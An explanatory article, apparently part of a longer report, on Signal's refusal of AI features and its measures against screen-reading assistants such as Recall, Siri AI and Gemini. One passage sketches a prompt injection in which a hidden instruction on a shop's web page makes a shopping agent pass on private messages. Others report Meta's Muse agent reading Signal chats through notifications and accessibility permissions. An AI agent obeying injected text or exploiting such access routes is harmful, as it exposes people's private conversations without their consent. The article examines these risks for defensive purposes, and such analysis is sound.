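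WhatsApp sees more demand for AI. According to Quartz, Alice Newton-Rex, its head of product, has described people asking AI how to respond to a tricky message from a friend or colleague. Both she and Whittaker have a product to promote, and neither gave a figure to support her remark. Even a large number of requests to Meta AI would be hard to interpret, because WhatsApp puts the assistant where people will press it by accident. A better measure would be how many people keep using summaries or translation after finding the feature in a settings menu.

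Demand for AI features on WhatsApp would not reliably indicate demand on Signal, since many people choose Signal because of what it leaves out. Still, some features have obvious uses even for people who aren't enthusiastic about AI. Transcribing voice messages would help a deaf user or someone in a meeting, and phones can already do this without a server. A blanket statement that nobody wants AI does not address these users' needs.

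Signal's refusal may also reduce users' privacy. If Bob cannot translate Carol's message inside Signal, he may paste it into an ordinary chatbot whose operator can read it. An on-device translator would keep at least some of that text on his phone. How much this matters depends on how often people paste messages into chatbots, which Signal cannot observe because it does not monitor their chats.

### The restatement in Berlin

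Whittaker repeated the refusal in 2026 at FIBE, a technology conference in Berlin. According to dev.ua's *No flashy AI features*, she said Signal would not add "a bunch of fancy AI features". She also promised that it would remain free of AI and "not be annoying". She presumably meant assistants and other generative features, not Signal's face-blurring tool.

She argued there that surveillance drives the economics of commercial platforms, while Signal has no investors to satisfy. This explains why Signal is free to ignore the fashion for assistants. It does not show that another company's assistant leaks messages, because a company's incentives cannot by themselves break good encryption. But incentives are relevant to her point about control. If a provider can change the guarantee, users have to consider what it would gain by doing so, and Meta earns its money from advertising.

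Whittaker also gave a more practical reason, according to dev.ua. Signal's small team, on a budget of about $50 million a year, has to spend more time on security as attackers use AI to search automatically for vulnerabilities. Building and maintaining a system like Private Processing would take time away from that work. Meta needed two outside audits before launching Private Processing, and it has to keep updating the software. Signal could reasonably decide that it lacks the time and money for this, even if it accepted that the technology works. A small translator on the phone would need much less of both, so this reason, too, counts mainly against an assistant on a server.

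## From refusing AI inside the app to blocking AI outside it, May 2025 to November 2026

Signal can keep an AI assistant out of its app, but it does not control the phone or computer the app runs on. Once the recipient's device has decrypted a message, the operating system displays the text and can copy it without breaking any encryption. This used to matter mainly to people with spyware on their devices. It began to matter to many more people when Microsoft, Apple and Google built AI features that read the screen in ordinary use.

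### Recall and the blank window

The first was Microsoft's Recall, which takes regular screenshots. Pogorelec (2026), in *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages*, explains that Recall also extracts the text from these screenshots and may retain messages the sender meant to disappear. If Carol sets a message to vanish after a day, Signal deletes it from Bob's computer on time, but Recall may still have a screenshot of it.

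Microsoft withdrew Recall after a security backlash and brought back a revised version in 2025, but jlund thought the revisions still left Signal's messages at risk. Signal therefore announced a Screen security setting for its Windows app on 21 May 2025 and turned it on by default on Windows 11.

The setting uses a Windows feature meant to stop people from copying films by taking screenshots. An app can put a digital rights management (DRM) flag on its window, and Windows then leaves the contents of that window out of every screenshot, including Recall's. This also prevents users from taking screenshots of their own chats. jlund added that screen readers and magnifiers, which people with impaired sight rely on, might not work correctly. Users can turn the setting off after confirming a warning.

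Signal used this flag because Microsoft had given developers no easy way to keep an app out of Recall. Microsoft already excluded private browsing windows by default, so it could evidently treat some windows as sensitive. Users can also tell Recall to ignore Signal, and Signal's help page *Screen Security* advises them to do that, or to switch Recall off, before they disable the block. This is good advice for people who know that Recall is running, but it does not help someone whose contact has never heard of it.

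### The case against agents

Recall only watches, whereas an AI agent also acts. Whittaker's example, which Bloomberg reported in June 2026, is a user who asks Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to do the Christmas shopping. To do the whole job unaided, an agent would need roughly the following:

- the user's contacts and messages, to work out who expects a present and what they might like
- the calendar, to know when each present has to arrive
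- the browser, including the user's accounts with shops
- a payment card and the recipients' addresses
- permission to send messages, in case it has to ask Bob what size Carol wears.

Every item on the list is reasonable for the task, but together they give one program access to most of a person's private life, including Signal messages, which are among the most useful parts. The agent can read those messages through the operating system without Signal's cooperation. Signal's promise of privacy then depends on whoever runs the agent. In 2025 jlund had already warned that agents could break the "blood-brain barrier between applications and operating systems".

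The example somewhat overstates how much access is necessary. A shopping agent could ask the user for a list of names and a budget, and then need only the browser, the addresses and the card. But an agent that asks fewer questions is more convenient, so companies competing for users have a reason to request broader access. Combining these permissions is also dangerous, because an agent that reads text from strangers and can send messages is a natural target for prompt injection. An instruction hidden on a shop's web page might make it pass on what Carol wrote.

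Signal took this case to the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Germany, in December 2025. In its talk, Signal proposed a "tourniquet", meaning measures to protect apps now while the larger problem is unsolved. Internet Safety Labs, which works on the safety of digital products, noted the talk's focus on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI agents to other software. These connections matter because an agent may pass on what it reads.

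### The measures of 20 November 2026

By then Apple's and Google's assistants could read the screen too. Siri AI, a new version of Apple's assistant, arrived with iOS 27 in September 2026 and can answer questions about whatever is on an iPhone's screen. Google's Gemini has a similar feature called screen context. Keverenge (2026) notes in *Signal is blocking screenshots* that Gemini can analyse the screen automatically, without the user having to share a screenshot.

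On 20 November Whittaker announced that Signal would restrict both. She wrote that the assistants capture messages and make them available to "whatever local database or remote server" they are using. At the start of her post she described them more cautiously as "potentially capturing and storing" Signal data, and she gave no example of Siri AI or Gemini keeping a message. The assistants can read the screen, but it is much less clear what happens to the text afterwards. Apple may process a Siri request on the phone or on its own servers, and the phone does not show which, according to anoni.net's *iOS 27.2 的 Siri AI 排除 App 設定* (2026), a Chinese-language guide to Siri's settings.

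Signal's protection, and what users can do for themselves, now depends on the operating system:

| System | AI feature | What Signal does | What users can do in the system's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 11 | Recall | Blocks screenshots by default | Turn Recall off or filter out Signal |
| iOS 27 | Siri AI | Blocks screenshots by default | Exclude Signal from Siri (iOS 27.2) |
| Android | Gemini and other assistants | Blocks screenshots once it detects an assistant | Turn off Gemini's screen context for all apps |
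| macOS 27 | Siri AI | Nothing | Exclude Signal from Siri |

On iPhones, the new "Block Siri AI" setting stops screenshots inside the app and in the app switcher, which shows thumbnails of open apps. Klosowski (2026) confirms in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* that users only need to update the app. When Pogorelec tried to take a screenshot, the image showed only Signal's logo on a white background.

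On Android, Signal waits until it detects an assistant trying to read the screen, then turns on Screen security, which blocks all screenshots of the app until the user turns it off. anoni.net's *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026) explains why Signal waits. Once Signal has disabled screenshots, it can't reliably detect attempts to take one on many manufacturers' versions of Android, though it can on Google's Pixel phones. If Signal blocked screenshots from the start, they would fail on many phones without explanation, and users would reasonably think something had broken.

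When Screen security turns on automatically, a prompt lets the user turn it off. According to anoni.net, which examined Signal's published code, the prompt then does not return for 90 days. Smalley (2026), in *Signal blocks screenshots by Apple, Google operating systems*, describes the change as a default ban on screenshots on Google's and Apple's systems. That is right for iOS 27 but too broad for Android, where nothing changes until an assistant tries to view the screen.

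Signal has found no reliable way to block screenshots on Macs. According to anoni.net, macOS protects only against continuous screen recording, while most agents take single screenshots. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), Apple announced that it would offer Siri AI in the European Union on Macs but not on iPhones or iPads, because of a dispute over the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. Signal users in the EU can therefore expect to encounter Siri AI mainly on Macs, where Signal cannot block it.

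### What still gets through

Whittaker calls the remedy incomplete. Blocking screenshots does not stop an agent from retrieving messages from the files that the app has stored on the device.

Notifications can also expose messages to AI outside the app, because they often contain the message text. Gemini can read them if the user has turned on Device Assistance. EFF suspects that most people have, since even setting a timer requires it, according to anoni.net's guide. Signal lets users hide message text from notifications, but they then have to open the app to read each message.

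Meta's AI agent, Muse, has already used this route. *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation.'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Muse reminded a Meta employee to answer a Signal message from her sister. Reuters tested the agent and published the results on 18 November 2026. *Meta Muse AI Read Signal Chats Through Android and Mac Permissions* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that Muse could read Signal messages through Android notifications and Mac permissions, without connecting to Signal directly. On Macs it used screenshots and accessibility tools, according to *META’S NEW AI ASSISTANT UNEXPECTEDLY ACCESSED PRIVATE SIGNAL CHATS* (Uniting Now, 2026).

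Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026) also reports that iPhones blocked the same requests, and that Apple said it had since restricted the accessibility route on Macs. A Meta spokesperson described the incidents as isolated and said Muse can reach other apps only through permissions users explicitly grant.

Signal staff and the AI Now Institute, which Whittaker co-founded, helped Reuters with the tests. Neither group was neutral, but it is easy to check whether an agent can repeat the text of a message. Meta's defence is probably accurate, but the employee's surprise suggests that people who grant a permission during setup do not always understand what it allows.

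Signal's developers had already added the iPhone setting to the code on 2 November, according to anoni.net, although the announcement came two days after the Reuters story and looks like a response to it. The new measures would not have stopped Muse in either case, since they do not cover notifications or Macs. Whittaker wants further tools against such third-party agents. She objects that they use accessibility settings, which exist to help people use their devices, as a "skeleton key". Operating system makers cannot simply close that route, because screen readers for blind people need it too.

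The largest gap is on other people's devices. Signal's setting protects only the device where it is turned on, so Carol's messages may still be exposed if Bob has turned his off, uses a Mac, or has an Android phone on which Signal cannot detect the assistant. The risk grows with the size of the group. If nine in ten devices had working protection, independently of one another, the chance that all ten people in a group had it would be about 35% (0.9^10).

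An unprotected device exposes the chat only if its owner also uses an assistant that reads the screen. Language support currently limits how many people can use one. Anoni.net reports that on 29 November, Gemini's screen context worked only in English and Siri AI worked in six languages. Apple had added five of those six in a single update, so this limit is unlikely to last.

### The controls that Apple and Google offer

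That update, iOS 27.2, also let iPhone users keep Siri out of a particular app. Apple's release notes of 26 October list a setting called Excluded Apps, which MacRumors' *Prevent Siri and Search From Accessing Specific iPhone Apps* (2026) describes as a single list that replaces the older App Access controls. EFF's *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI* (2026) welcomed the setting as something the group had campaigned for. According to anoni.net's guide, neither users nor developers could stop Siri AI from reading the screen in a particular app before the update. Once Bob excludes Signal, he cannot ask Siri about anything on Signal's screen.

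The Excluded Apps list is more precise than Signal's own block because it doesn't block ordinary screenshots. An iPhone user who needs screenshots could exclude Signal from Siri and then turn off "Block Siri AI". If the exclusion works as EFF describes, Siri would still be unable to read chats in Signal, although Signal couldn't protect any screenshots the user saved. However, users have to know about the list and add Signal to it. On Macs, where Signal has no block, the list is the only protection Signal can recommend.

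Google does not let users turn off screen context for individual apps. They can only turn it off for all apps at once, and even then they can still ask Gemini about the screen manually. Users can remove individual apps from Gemini's list of connected apps, but that list controls direct connections between Gemini and an app, which Signal has never offered. A user who wants Gemini to use screen context in other apps but ignore Signal has to rely on Signal to detect Gemini.

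### When the user wants the assistant to look

Bob may want an assistant to read his messages. Cluley accepts in *Signal blocks AI assistants from snooping on your encrypted messages* that some people may find it very convenient for their phone to read the screen and add an event to their calendar. Bob owns the phone, Carol chose to send him the message, and he could type the date into the calendar himself, so it is fair to ask why Signal should block the assistant.

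Signal answers that the messages are not only Bob's. Whittaker writes that capturing them "imperils the privacy of all the participants in a conversation". *AI SNITCHES*, by the digital rights group Fight for the Future, says that Recall likewise threatens anyone whose messages its users receive. The argument is persuasive when an assistant keeps messages that Carol had set to disappear. It is also persuasive against features that capture the screen automatically, because Bob is then not choosing to share anything in particular. It is much weaker for the calendar, where Bob picks one message for an ordinary purpose and Carol probably hopes he will write down the date.

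Signal does not give Carol a say either. Bob can turn the block off, and Whittaker does not mention any notice to Carol when he does. WhatsApp's Advanced Chat Privacy at least applies to everyone in a conversation and leaves a notice when someone changes it. Signal's block is on by default, so it protects people who have never thought about the question and lets everyone else decide. That default meets EFF's standard that AI in an operating system should never reach encrypted conversations unless the user has opted in.

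The default still inconveniences people with no interest in AI. Someone who receives threats on Signal may need a screenshot as evidence, and on an iPhone they must first work out that a setting named after Siri is blocking it. A blind user may rely on an assistant to describe the screen. The 2025 warning about accessibility software concerned Windows, and Whittaker does not discuss whether the phone versions cause similar trouble. She acknowledges that developers cannot easily restrict AI access without "drastic compromises to the core user experience".

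### What Signal wants from Apple, Google and Microsoft

Signal would not need to block everyone's screenshots if it could refuse access to AI alone. Whittaker makes two demands of the three companies:

1. They should give developers an easy, documented way to opt an app out of AI access, covering the screen, files, notifications and other system functions, without damaging the app's main uses.
2. They should publish better documentation of how their agents work, and especially of how they obtain and process data.

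The opt-out looks technically feasible, at least for the screen. Apple already lets users keep Siri out of an app, and Microsoft keeps Recall out of private browsing windows. Signal wants developers to be able to make that choice in advance for all their users.

Other companies might use the same power for worse reasons. Meta could block rival assistants from WhatsApp while keeping its own, and a shop could stop an agent from comparing its prices with a competitor's. One remedy would be to let users overrule the developer, as Signal already does with its own block. Whittaker mentions only developers in her demand and does not say whether they or users should make the final decision.

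Better documentation is easier to support, because it would help users and researchers whatever they think of AI agents. Signal's developers spent months on what Whittaker calls forensic investigations of Android and iOS, trying to learn what happens when an assistant reads an app. This is a lot of work for a small organisation, and Signal may have to repeat some of it whenever Apple or Google changes its system.

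The companies have said little in public. Apple did not immediately respond to Smalley, and Microsoft and Google declined to comment. Whittaker is "cautiously optimistic" because Google and Apple are talking to Signal about how their assistants should treat private apps. She does not mention talks with Microsoft.
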